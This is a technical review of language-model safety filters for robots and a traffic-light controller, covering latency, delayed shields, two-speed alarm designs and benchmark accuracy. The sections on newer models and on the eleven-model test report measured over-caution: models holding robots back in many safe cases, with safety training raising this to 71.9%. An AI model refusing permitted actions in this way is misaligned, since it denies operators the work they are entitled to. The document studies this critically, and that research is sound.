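A designer who plans for the average latency will leave too little distance for the slow answers, as the gap between the last two rows shows. The formula also assumes that the hazard is already visible in the image that the model receives. If the robot sends a new image only after the previous verdict comes back, a hazard that appears just after one image is not captured until the next. The delay can then be almost twice the latency, and a 2-second model needs up to 6.75 m. If the hazard is a person walking toward the robot at 1.4 m/s, they cover 4.2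 m during the 2-second wait and the second of braking, which raises the original 3.75 m to 7.95 m.

If the robot can't detect things any farther away, it has to drive more slowly. With S metres of visible floor ahead, setting D equal to S gives the highest safe speed:

v = −bL + √(b²L² + 2bS).

At a corner with 3 m of visible floor, a 2-second verdict limits the robot to 1.24 m/s and a 6-second verdict limits it to 0.49 m/s. A 0.1-second verdict would not slow it down. The robot can therefore be safe with a slow judge, but it makes fewer deliveries.

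When a warning arrives also depends on how early the model recognises the danger. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on recordings of robots among people and obstacles, and sorted the warnings into actionable, too early, too late and missed. Qwen was the best overall at classifying situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, but InternVL was better at early warning in several configurations. A model that classifies individual images well therefore won't necessarily warn in time.

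### A verdict on a state that has passed

If a verdict takes 2 seconds, the robot moves 3 m and takes 20 actions between capturing the image and receiving the verdict. A veto can't undo those actions, and a verdict of "safe" may no longer be true. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) identifies the same problem in navigation robots whose fast planner takes guidance from a slow vision-language model.

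Shields can handle delay rigorously because they have a model of what can happen during it. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields for observations that arrive up to δ steps late. Such a shield has the last observed state and a queue of the δ actions chosen since. These determine the forward set, which contains every state the world could be in now. The shield allows an action only if the system can still stay safe whichever of those states is the true one, even though later observations will be late too. When it has to replace an action, it can pick the one that keeps the possible states the most steps from danger on average.

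On the straight track from the previous section, a delay does no harm as long as the hazard stands still, because software can replay the queued actions and calculate exactly where the robot is. Now suppose the hazard is a person who can move one position per step. If the shield last observed the person at position 8 two steps ago, the person could now be anywhere from 6 to 10, and the shield has to plan for 6.

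To compute a delayed shield, the software first solves the game without delay and then raises the delay one step at a time. Before each round it discards the states already lost, since a state that is lost under a short delay is also lost under a longer one. Computation time can still grow exponentially with the delay. For a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the computation took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps. The car never broke the safety rule in these tests, although rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no action it could certify.

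Delay also made the shields intervene more often. In another test, a robot collected treasures in a grid while a child chased it. With no delay, the robot's average score was 42.5, and the shield intervened 91 times in 2,000 steps. With three steps of delay, the score fell to 26.8 and the interventions rose to 122. The first step of delay alone reduced the score by 19%.

A verdict that takes 2 seconds arrives 20 steps late for the warehouse robot, far more than the three steps in these tests, so a delayed shield would need a coarser time step. A more basic problem is that a verdict of "safe" contains no location that software could adjust for the delay. A slow model is therefore more useful when it reports where objects are. For example, if it reports where a person was 2 seconds ago, ordinary software can enlarge that spot by the distance a person can walk in 2 seconds and keep the robot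 out of the larger region.

### Speeding up the judge

Engineering can remove much of the delay. Runwal and colleagues' model took about 25 seconds per image before they optimised it. Most of the gain seems to have come from faster software for attention, the step in which the model relates the parts of its input to each other, since the model took 0.485 seconds with that software even at ordinary 16-bit precision. Compressing the model's numbers to 4 bits saves memory but can make it miss many more anomalies. With one 4-bit format, the model flagged only 10.6% of the real anomalies on video, although the same format had performed competitively on still images. A compressed monitor therefore needs to be tested again on the kind of input it will receive.

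A smaller model is another option. Ahmad and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model answered in less than half the cloud model's time, but it got 28% right on a benchmark of questions about robot scenes, compared with 41% for the larger model.

Distillation goes further by training a small network to reproduce what a larger model does. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) condenses a teacher model's long written reasoning into a compact form for a robot policy, and in some of its examples the short version avoids the teacher's mistakes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* also divides the work between a large model and small ones, though it doesn't distil a judge. A vision-language model runs once at the start of the task, for about 7 seconds, and small networks then check each camera frame in about 30 ms. Small networks can meet the warehouse robot's deadline even on embedded hardware. In *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping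 for Construction AMRs* (2026), an on-board system that marks hazards such as wet mud took 89 ms on average and 119 ms at the 99th percentile.

The construction robot's network isn't a language model, however, and it recognises only the kinds of hazard it was trained on. A distilled judge may have the same limitation, since the small network may not recognise a person on a ladder if the language model never labelled one for it.

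### Working around a slow judge

The simplest way to handle a slow filter is to make the controller wait for each verdict. If the warehouse robot stood still for 2 seconds before every tenth of a second of driving, it would be idle 95% of the time. Much shorter delays also slow control. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), adding a language model to rewrite a robot policy's instructions cut the policy's planning rate from 14.7 to 3.6 times a second.

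Most designs therefore let the controller keep acting while the model runs. The robot in *IntentNav* (2026) calls its vision-language model when it is 0.5 m from the next waypoint. At its average speed of 0.27 m/s, it takes about 1.85 seconds to arrive, which is long enough for the whole decision, at about 1.40 seconds. The warehouse robot would cover the same half metre in a third of a second, before the decision was ready. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) runs a 319 ms scene-interpretation module alongside an action module that takes under 5 ms, so the actions rely on scene information that is 164 ms old on average.

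These systems use the language model for guidance. A safety filter that works this way fails open until the verdict arrives, because the proposed action reaches the motors first. The language model can then stop only later actions, so something faster has to check the current one.

A judge can also check a batch of future actions at once. *Foresight* (2026) uses a learned world model to look for coming failures once every 16 control steps. Each check takes 183 ms, which is too slow to run at every step but fast enough to run once per batch. However, the last actions in a batch then depend on an old image. If a judge took 2 seconds to check each 2-second batch of the warehouse robot's actions, the robot would have to submit each batch 2 seconds before starting it. By the final action, the image would be 4 seconds old and the robot would have moved 6 m. Many imitation policies already output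 actions in batches, but a reinforcement learning controller usually chooses one action at a time, so the filter would also need a simulator to predict the controller's next actions.

Finally, designers can reserve the language model for decisions that change slowly. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, call one only when a person gives the robot a new instruction, such as to slow down near a sofa. The model converts the instruction into a rule, which a conventional filter enforces at every control step. That filter needs to look only a short way ahead because the robot can brake to a stop. If the language model's answer never arrives, which Du and Chan compare to losing a packet on a network, a system like this can keep the previous rule. But the old rule may be wrong for the new scene, and the system creates no rule for a hazard that nobody mentions.

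### A fast check, a slow judge and a planner that buys time

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast check at every step with a slow language model that runs only after that check raises an alarm. Its main addition is a planner that keeps alternative actions available to the robot until the slow model returns its verdict.

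The fast check compares the present with the robot's ordinary experience. Beforehand, software describes many normal scenes in words and uses a small language model to convert each description into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar meanings lie close together. In operation it does the same with each new observation and calculates

s(eₜ) = −max over i of (eᵢ · eₜ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eₜ‖),

where eₜ is the new embedding and the eᵢ are the stored ones. The score is high when even the closest stored scene is quite different. A score above a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the scores for normal scenes, raises an alarm. This is quick because the small model doesn't have to generate any text.

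An alarm means only that the scene is unusual. A larger language model then reads the description and decides whether the robot should continue or go to one of several recovery regions, such as a second landing site. The robot must be able to stay safely in each region indefinitely.

At every step, the planner computes one plan toward the goal and one plan to each recovery region it is keeping available. All the plans must begin with the same action, so taking that action leaves the recovery plans open. The recovery plans must also share their first K steps, where K is the longest the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the robot follows these shared steps, usually slowing down, until the answer is due and the plans separate.

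Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find such plans at the start, the robot always stays within its physical constraints and always has at least one recovery region within reach. If the language model chooses one of the available regions, the robot gets there within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the length of the plans. The proof assumes an accurate model of the robot's motion and an answer within K steps. It doesn't assume that the answer is a good one, and it doesn't cover hazards that the fast check misses.

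They tested the planner in 500 simulated drone flights, with an anomaly at a random moment and up to 1.5 seconds for the language model to answer. The drone reached the chosen region every time. The earlier planner from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, which keeps recovery routes open but doesn't account for the model's delay, succeeded in 23% of flights. A planner that looked for a route only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. The perfect score follows from the proof when its assumptions hold. The 23% is more informative because it shows that a fallback available when the alarm sounds is often gone by the time the model answers.

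On a real drone's onboard computer, the object detector took 25 ms, the embedding model 28 ms and the planner 23 ms, fast enough to run about ten cycles a second. Queried through the cloud, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. The researchers timed 500 GPT-3.5 queries and set K to the 95th percentile, 4.3 seconds, so about one answer in 20 would arrive too late for the proof to apply. No answer was late during the flights, and the researchers did not specify what the drone should do if one were. The drone, limited to 1 m/s, diverted to a second landing site when another drone occupied the first, and to a holding zone when both were occupied. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered an alarm, the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

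The weak point is the fast check, because any hazard it misses never reaches the slow model. In simulated driving scenes with accurate object descriptions, the 28 ms embedding model caught 69% of anomalies. A larger one caught 95% but took 0.32 seconds, more than three cycles of the control loop. Both raised false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. At ten checks a second, independent errors would cause a false alarm about every 2 seconds of normal operation. With a 3.1-second wait after each one, the robot would spend about 60% of its time waiting for the language model. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figure could be much lower, but the design saves time only if alarms are rare.

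### Later designs

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) runs a drone's slow models before an emergency. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing spots, which takes 5.8 seconds, and a language model lists dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes 3.7 to 15.7 seconds depending on the model. The drone stores the answers. When an alarm goes off, it checks its surroundings against the stored dangers by comparing embeddings, which takes 11 ms, and a planner finds a route in 1.28 seconds. The warehouse robot would drive another 1.9 m during that planning time alone.

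The same method can distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one. On data from a legged robot in a room under construction, its best embedding model caught 82% of unsafe scene descriptions with 2% false alarms. OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted at runtime, caught all of them but with 30% false alarms. The stored list makes the check fast, but the check will probably miss a danger that resembles nothing on the list.

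*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies the two-speed pattern to ships, with a cloud model that allows one check every 1 to 2 seconds. In a small test with edited images, the fast check caught every hazard and raised false alarms on about 4% of normal images. An alarm starts a fallback manoeuvre that continues until a human takes control, so the ship doesn't need a quick answer from the language model.

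Runwal and colleagues' model returns a verdict in about half a second, fast enough to do without a separate alarm. They propose running it once or twice a second beside a car's control loop, and argue that the hazards it is meant to detect develop over seconds. That is reasonable for debris visible from far away. But a car at 20 m/s covers 10 m in half a second, before it begins to brake, so ordinary collision avoidance still has to handle a child who runs into the road.

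## Tests of whether language models recognise unsafe situations

A filter that judges actions quickly is of little use if it is often wrong. Researchers usually measure a model's accuracy offline, by giving it recorded or simulated scenes and comparing its answers with known labels, without a robot acting on those answers.

### The eleven-model test

Tabbara and colleagues simulated a robot arm moving groceries around a table that also held a milk carton, a wine bottle and a black book. An imitation policy drove the arm without a filter, and 88.6% of the 5,000 runs contained at least one violation. The researchers drew 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states from these runs. Each of eleven vision-language models received a view of the scene, a view from the arm's wrist and a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle", and had to answer "failure" or "not failure".

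The prompt's definition of failure included the arm touching, moving, tilting or toppling a named object, even by pushing something else into it. A toppled bottle still counted as a failure after the arm had moved away. The labels came from the simulator's records, so they didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the image.

| Model | Failures caught | Safe states cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
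| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model trained for spatial and physical reasoning, did best overall but missed nearly half of the failures. Four open models called almost everything safe, which gave them about 50% accuracy because the test set was balanced. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most failures but raised a false alarm on almost two thirds of the safe states. With 250 failures in the test, each catch rate is uncertain by about 6 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank the top three commercial models on misses. GPT-5.4-mini clearly raised more false alarms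 than the other two.

Tabbara and colleagues also asked the models to pick the safer of two images, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.5 was right 65.2% of the time, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was right 57.8% of the time. Another test used ten-frame clips, which might have helped with failures that are hard to identify from a still image, such as a bottle starting to fall. The best model detected only 37.6% of the clips that contained a failure and scored 54.7% overall. About 68% of the clips contained a failure, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored higher than every model.

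The models' errors on simple questions about the scene help explain the misses. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 correctly identified the object the gripper was holding 74.2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 46.0% of the time. They correctly identified the object closest to the gripper 73.0% and 52.2% of the time, respectively. A model that can't identify what the arm is holding is unlikely to recognise that the held object is touching the bottle.

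### What these error rates mean in operation

Half of the test images showed failures, but unsafe states are usually much rarer in operation. For example, if a fifth of all 300-step episodes contained a violation lasting 15 steps, 1% of the states that a filter checks would be unsafe. A fifth is realistic for some robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports that tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes on the benchmark *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026).

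Among 10,000 checked states, 100 would then be unsafe. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would catch about 56 of them and miss 44. It would also raise false alarms on 4.8% of the 9,900 safe states, or about 475. If *p* is the share of states that are unsafe, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f) = 0.00564 / (0.00564 + 0.04752) ≈ 10.6%,

or about one in nine. On the balanced test images, 92% of the same model's alarms were right. The false-alarm rate rests on only 12 mistakes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one alarm in six to one in fifteen. At ten checks a second, the model would raise about 1,700 false alarms an hour. And a verdict of "safe" would only lower the chance that the state is unsafe from 1% to about 0.5%.

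The chance of missing at least one hazard also grows with the number of hazards. If a robot meets ten hazards and the model has an independent 56.4% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.564¹⁰, or about 0.3%.

Consecutive real frames share the lighting, the camera angle and whatever is blocking the view, so they are not independent. This makes repeated checks of a single hazard less useful. If errors were independent, ten checks of the same toppled bottle would have a 0.02% chance of all missing it. If all ten checks always gave the same result, that chance would be 43.6%, the same as for one check.

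If a model has a 56.4% chance of catching each of ten separate hazards, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 0.3% chance of catching all ten. If the hazards are so alike that the model catches all or none, the chance of catching all ten rises to 56.4%, and the chance of missing all ten rises to 43.6%. The average number caught is 5.6 in both cases. When hazards are alike, assuming independence therefore underestimates both the chance of a perfect record and the chance that the model misses an entire kind of hazard every time it occurs.

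### Recognising a collision and predicting one

In the eleven-model test, the models judged whether an image already showed a failure. A filter has to judge whether a proposed action will lead to one, and none of the test images came with a proposed action. In the straight-track example from the section on proofs, the test corresponds to recognising that the robot has reached position 5, whereas a filter would have to recognise at position 2 that keeping speed 2 leaves no way to stop.

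Predicting a collision requires a judgement about motion, but it may be easier in some respects than detecting one, because the model doesn't have to spot a light touch in a small image. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested both abilities in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*. They gave three models short clips, each showing three moments from a simulation of a four-legged robot sharing rooms with a person. In one task, the model had to say whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it had to say whether either kind of collision was about to happen. Each task had 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers.

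The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct and averages the result over the three answers. The models' best scores were 56% for recognising the current state and 51% for early warning. A human expert with the full set of camera views scored 74% and 75%.

On average, the models recognised 39% of collisions with the person and 21% of collisions with the surroundings. When asked to warn of collisions that were about to happen, they flagged 57% and 34% respectively, but their accuracy on safe clips fell from 76–79% to 39–47%. Asking for a warning made the models raise more alarms, both true and false, so the higher detection rates are not evidence of better foresight.

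Near misses, in which the robot and the person came close without touching, were a particular problem. GPT-5.5 raised an alarm on 77% of these clips when given colour images from the robot's arm camera and the person's viewpoint. The human expert raised one on 47% with the same views and 22% with all the cameras. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6's rate was as low as 14% with one type of depth image, but it missed many collisions with the surroundings.

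The warnings would also come late. The clips of imminent collisions with a person ended between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact. The warehouse robot covers 1 m in 0.67 seconds and needs 0.75 m to brake, so even in the clip that ended earliest before contact, the warning would have to arrive within about 0.17 seconds. The language models timed in the previous section took at least half a second.

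A small test on real recordings suggests that the errors come from poor distance estimates. GPT-5.5 estimated the distance between robot and person, and its label agreed with its own estimate in 49 of 50 clips. But for the current state, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with distances from motion capture.

That is a reason to give a judge measured distances instead of making it estimate them. Farooq and colleagues tried something similar on 34,912 frames from three sets of robot recordings, and found that adding laser and motion data to the images can improve classification scores that weight each safety class equally. Depth images alone did not reliably help in Wang, Xu and Huang's tests. A depth image gives distances from the camera, which the model still has to convert into distances from the robot's body.

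### The ASIMOV benchmarks

ASIMOV is Google DeepMind's series of physical-safety tests. In the first, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the reference answers on about 90% of questions based on hospital injury reports. These questions were in text, and later versions of the tests show that the text format affects results.

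*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) also started from injury reports. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model must name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a given action, such as telling the grandmother, would eliminate, reduce, increase or not change the risk. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score was 74% for judging the effect of an action, which is much closer to what a filter must judge, and 66% for judging the severity of the remaining risk.

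Accuracy fell again when the researchers turned scenarios into generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds. The gap between text and video in recognising risks was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, in which time the warehouse robot travels 1.1 m.

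A third part of the benchmark gave models an image and a physical limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked them to point to the objects the robot could handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of answers included an object that broke the limit. Reasoning for longer before answering helped, especially for small models, but it adds delay. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on only 200 additional examples, which gave it the lowest violation rate of any model they tested and made its reasoning about half as long.

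These results suggest that language models are better used to supply general knowledge about hazards than to judge individual frames. However, the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones have a different pattern of errors.

### Newer models and excessive caution

Google replaced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with ER 2 in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new model is better at following safety constraints and detecting nearby people, and that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. Its average error in locating key events in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, was 0.96 seconds. In the same release, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands,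 recognises impossible tasks and asks a human when uncertain. Google DeepMind (2026) nevertheless tells users in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work.

The most recent broad comparison is *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 1,632 decisions for a robot in 844 generated scenes of homes, workplaces and public places. Each decision comes with either a single image or a sequence. The model can go ahead, go ahead under stated constraints, refuse or ask a question. With a sequence, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a human. A decision counts as complete only if the response, the explanation of the risk and the next action are all acceptable. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%.

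For a filter, the kinds of error matter more than the total. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 let the robot proceed in only 4.6% of the cases that required an intervention, but held it back in 49.2% of the safe cases. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 6.5% and 41.7% on single images, and 7.0% and 26.3% on sequences. The sequence figures for safe cases are rough because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 57.

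If every response except "go ahead" counts as an alarm and 1% of states are unsafe, GPT-6 Astra's results on sequences imply that about one alarm in 29 is right. For Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in the eleven-model test, the figure is one in nine, but it missed far more unsafe cases. The safe cases in a benchmark are probably harder to judge than an empty aisle, so the false-alarm rate in a warehouse could be much lower, though the benchmark can't be used to estimate by how much.

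GPT-5.5 took part in three of these tests, sometimes missing danger and sometimes being too cautious. In the eleven-model test, it missed 47% of failures and raised false alarms on 9% of safe states. On EmbodiSafety's single images, it missed about 6% of the cases that required an intervention and held back in 53% of the safe ones. It also raised alarms on 77% of near misses, which looks like excessive caution. The scenes differ, but the questions probably explain part of the variation. A model asked whether the arm has touched a bottle may report contact only when it is visible, while a model offered the answer "go ahead under constraints" can choose it without penalty. Error rates from one prompt therefore don't carry over to another, and a designer has to measure them with the exact question that the filter will use.

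Safety training can make models too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained two small open models on 40,000 safety examples. On sequences, both models then caught every case that required an intervention, but they also held back in 71.9% of the safe cases.

A filter that edits actions must also handle a danger correctly after recognising it. In sequences where the right response was to continue under constraints, GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling failed in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen that response and correctly identified the risk.

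### Coverage by type of hazard

An average error rate may not show that a judge never recognises some kinds of hazard. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts the hazards for robot policies into 13 categories, grouped by whether they arise from physical interaction, instructions or perception. Both *ForesightSafety-VLA* and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) test whether policies act safely, not whether a monitor recognises danger. For a filter, sorting hazards by the information needed to recognise them is more useful.

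Geometric hazards, which depend on distance and contact, are easy to define but were a weak point in Wang, Xu and Huang's tests. About half of the errors on imminent collisions with the surroundings involved attributing the danger to the person in the room instead. Laser scanners and conventional filters measure distance directly, so there is little reason to leave these hazards to a language model.

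Semantic hazards, such as an open cup of water above a laptop, come from what an object is or what state it is in. High scores on written injury scenarios suggest that a language model can add the most coverage for these hazards. But the model must recognise the relevant property in an image, which may not show it. For example, a sealed box looks much the same whether it weighs 5 kg or 25 kg.

Dynamic hazards depend on motion, which a single image does not record. Some are also very brief, such as a spike in contact force in *SafeVLA-Bench* that ended within one control step. A judge that checks the scene once or twice a second would almost certainly miss that spike, and a camera might not record any sign of it, so a force sensor would be a better monitor.

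Delayed hazards are harder to test because the harm comes some time after the action. When the warehouse robot drives through spilled oil, nothing has gone wrong yet, but a person may slip in the next aisle an hour later. Tests that label the current state can't measure whether a model would have objected to driving through the oil. Wang, Xu and Huang's early-warning task covers at most about the next second. Harm may be easy to recognise once it has occurred, but a filter would then be too late to prevent it. In another *SafeVLA-Bench* example, the robot displaced a nearby object, which stayed out of place until the end of the episode.

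Finally, the sensors may not record the hazard. A colour camera doesn't measure heat or voltage, and it can't capture contact on the far side of the robot. For collisions with the surroundings, Wang, Xu and Huang's human expert had an F1 score of only 34% with the two basic views, about the same as GPT-5.5. The expert's score rose to 60% with the additional cameras. A better model would therefore not have solved the problem without better views. Tabbara and colleagues had similar trouble with the filter they trained, because when the arm and an obstacle overlapped in the image, it was hard to tell whether they were touching or one was behind the other.

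### Rules that are ambiguous or do not match the scene

Every test above defines danger, but a user's rule often won't. "Stay away from ladders" doesn't specify a distance or whether a folded ladder against the wall counts. Tabbara and colleagues needed a long prompt to define "avoid the wine bottle". A different definition, such as one that ignored a bottle already lying on its side, would have changed which images counted as failures.

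Benchmarks tend to leave out cases on which people disagree. Jindal and colleagues removed written scenarios with low agreement among their five raters, and kept only videos where the raters gave similar times for the last moment at which intervention was possible. This makes the labels more reliable, but the benchmark then barely tests models on ambiguous situations. Cui and colleagues reviewed their examples, but the majority answer of three other experts still differed from the reference answer in 6% of single-image cases and 8% of sequences.

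A rule can also name an object that isn't there. Tabbara and colleagues tested their learned filter by telling it to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the only objects of that colour were cylinders. The filter guided the arm to blocks of the right colour in the correct order in 64% of runs, compared with 72% when the instruction said "cylinder". Choosing the nearest match would suit a user who had used the wrong word, but a user who really meant a cube would want the robot to stop.

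An object missing from the vision system's report is more dangerous when the rule is to avoid that object. If a warehouse robot has a rule about avoiding ladders and its vision system reports none, either the aisle has no ladder or the system failed to recognise one. Treating the rule as satisfied would let the robot drive at a ladder the system missed, but stopping whenever the system doesn't report an object named in a rule would keep the robot parked in most aisles. The language model can prompt the user to clarify the rule's wording before work begins, but the user can't know in advance whether the camera will recognise a ladder in a dark aisle, so engineers have to measure how often the vision system misses ladders.

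## Simulations in which a language model overrules a learned controller

A wrong verdict in an offline test only lowers the score by one point, but in operation it changes what the machine does next and therefore every situation that follows. Simulators let researchers measure these effects without endangering anyone. In several studies, a language model checks a reinforcement learning controller's actions before the simulator executes them, though some of these studies use the model only while the controller is learning.

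### GPT-4 at a traffic light

The fullest example is *iLLM-TSC*, a traffic-light system that Pang and colleagues tested on one simulated four-way intersection with four signal phases. The controller learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, and bases its choices on speeds, lane occupancy and queue lengths. Software sends each choice to GPT-4 with a prompt that describes which phase serves which lanes, how full the lanes are, how many cars are waiting and where there are emergency vehicles. GPT-4 explains its decision and gives the number of a final phase, which the lights then follow. If the software can't read a phase number from the answer, it queries GPT-4 again. After three unreadable answers, the controller's original choice runs unchecked.

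Failing open does little damage in this study because none of the available phases can cause a crash. Each phase gives a green light only to movements that don't conflict, and three seconds of yellow separate one phase from the next. The worst outcome is that somebody waits too long. The study therefore tests whether GPT-4 sets good priorities, but provides little evidence about whether it can recognise a physically dangerous action.

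Pang and colleagues compared the system with a fixed timetable and several other controllers, first with perfect data and then with noisy data and a 20% chance of losing each transmission. ADLight, EMVLight and SARL-TSC are reinforcement learning controllers. EMVLight takes emergency vehicles into account, and SARL-TSC is designed to cope with impaired data. The table gives mean waiting times in seconds.

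| Controller | Ordinary vehicles, perfect data | Emergency vehicles, perfect data | Ordinary vehicles, lost data | Emergency vehicles, lost data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 22.6 | 40.5 | unaffected | unaffected |
| ADLight | 18.6 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| EMVLight | 17.4 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| SARL-TSC | 14.3 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| iLLM-TSC | 16.4 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 9.5 |

The paper's main result is that iLLM-TSC cut average waiting time by 17.5% compared with ADLight when data went missing, from 20.6 to 17.0 seconds. Compared with SARL-TSC, the reduction was about 10%. With perfect data, ordinary vehicles waited 2.1 seconds less under SARL-TSC than under iLLM-TSC, because SARL-TSC ignored emergency vehicles, which waited 31 seconds.

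None of these baselines is the same PPO controller with GPT-4 switched off, so the comparisons don't measure the effect of the filter alone. ADLight also uses PPO, but its controller receives a different description of the intersection, so part of the 17.5% could come from differences between the two controllers.

Some percentages in the text also disagree with the table. The text says that iLLM-TSC improved emergency vehicles' waiting time by 35% over EMVLight when data went missing, but the table shows a fall from 13.0 to 9.5 seconds, which is 27%. The text also says that with perfect data, vehicles in general waited 19.4% longer under EMVLight than under iLLM-TSC, but the table's figures of 17.4 and 16.4 seconds differ by 6%. Under iLLM-TSC, emergency vehicles waited less when data went missing than when it was perfect, although their total travel time rose from 80.5 to 92.0 seconds. There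 is no obvious reason why worse data should shorten their waits. Emergency vehicles are rare, so I would guess that these averages come from few vehicles and that differences of 2 or 3 seconds mean little.

### Extra information or better judgement?

GPT-4's input included the locations of the emergency vehicles, which the controller's input lacked. This confound matters more than any of the arithmetic, because a filter with more information can improve a controller's decisions even if it would do no better with the same information. A one-line program could have used the vehicle locations to give a green light to any lane where an emergency vehicle was waiting.

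The engineers had in effect already written that line, since the prompt states that emergency vehicles have priority through intersections. Pang and colleagues also tested shorter prompts. In the example they show, GPT-4 without this hint identified the emergency vehicle but still tended to favour the movement with the most traffic. With an even shorter prompt, it failed to determine which phase the vehicle needed.

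EMVLight offers a partial check because it is a learned controller that has the missing information. With perfect data, emergency vehicles waited 10.0 seconds under EMVLight and 11.5 under iLLM-TSC, so GPT-4 had no advantage over a controller with that information. With lost data, they waited 3.5 seconds less under iLLM-TSC than under EMVLight. But the simulated noise applies to the five traffic measurements for each movement, which don't include the emergency flag, so GPT-4 seems to have received the flag intact.

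The same doubt applies to the missing readings. The noise model turns lost readings into zeros, but in the worked example the text given to GPT-4 shows the lost value as −1, which GPT-4 correctly interprets as missing data. GPT-4 sensibly rejects the controller's choice, a phase serving two nearly empty lanes, and gives a green light to a queue of 21 vehicles. But if the controller received a zero where GPT-4 received a −1, it could not have detected that anything was wrong. Ordinary software could also have discarded the −1 and served the longest known queue.

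If the data for each of the eight movements in this simulation has an independent 20% chance of getting lost, at least one movement's data is missing in 83% of decisions. Engineers would normally handle such a common fault by training the controller on faulty data or by reusing the last good reading.

The design is reasonable in that GPT-4 can take in a new fact in words, whereas a learned controller would need new inputs and more training. A city that wanted to give priority to school buses could add a sentence to the prompt. For one or two known events, though, a short program is cheaper and more predictable. The language model has the advantage only when there are too many possible events to list, and the simulation contains just one event, which the designers had anticipated.

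Running the PPO controller alone, with the one-line priority rule, and with a GPT-4 that doesn't receive the emergency flag would distinguish between the explanations. If the one-line rule matched GPT-4, the gain would come from the extra information. If GPT-4 still shortened waits without the flag, GPT-4's judgement would be the better explanation.

### Unreported overrides

Pang and colleagues describe three cases, and GPT-4 handles all three well. They don't report how often GPT-4 overruled the controller, how many of its changes made things worse, how long the queries took or how many times they ran each simulation.

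An average can hide harmful overrides, so their number matters. GPT-4 could have produced the same mean by saving a little time at most decisions, or by saving a lot at a few and making many others slightly worse. An engineer would want to deploy a filter of the first kind and restrict one of the second kind to emergencies.

A simulator makes it easy to check whether the filter or the controller made the better choice. Whenever they disagree, the software can copy the state of the intersection and continue from it twice, once with each choice. *RESCUE* compared outcomes in this way for robot monitors. Nobody can rerun traffic on a real street, so a study that leaves this comparison out of its simulation loses information that will be hard to recover later.

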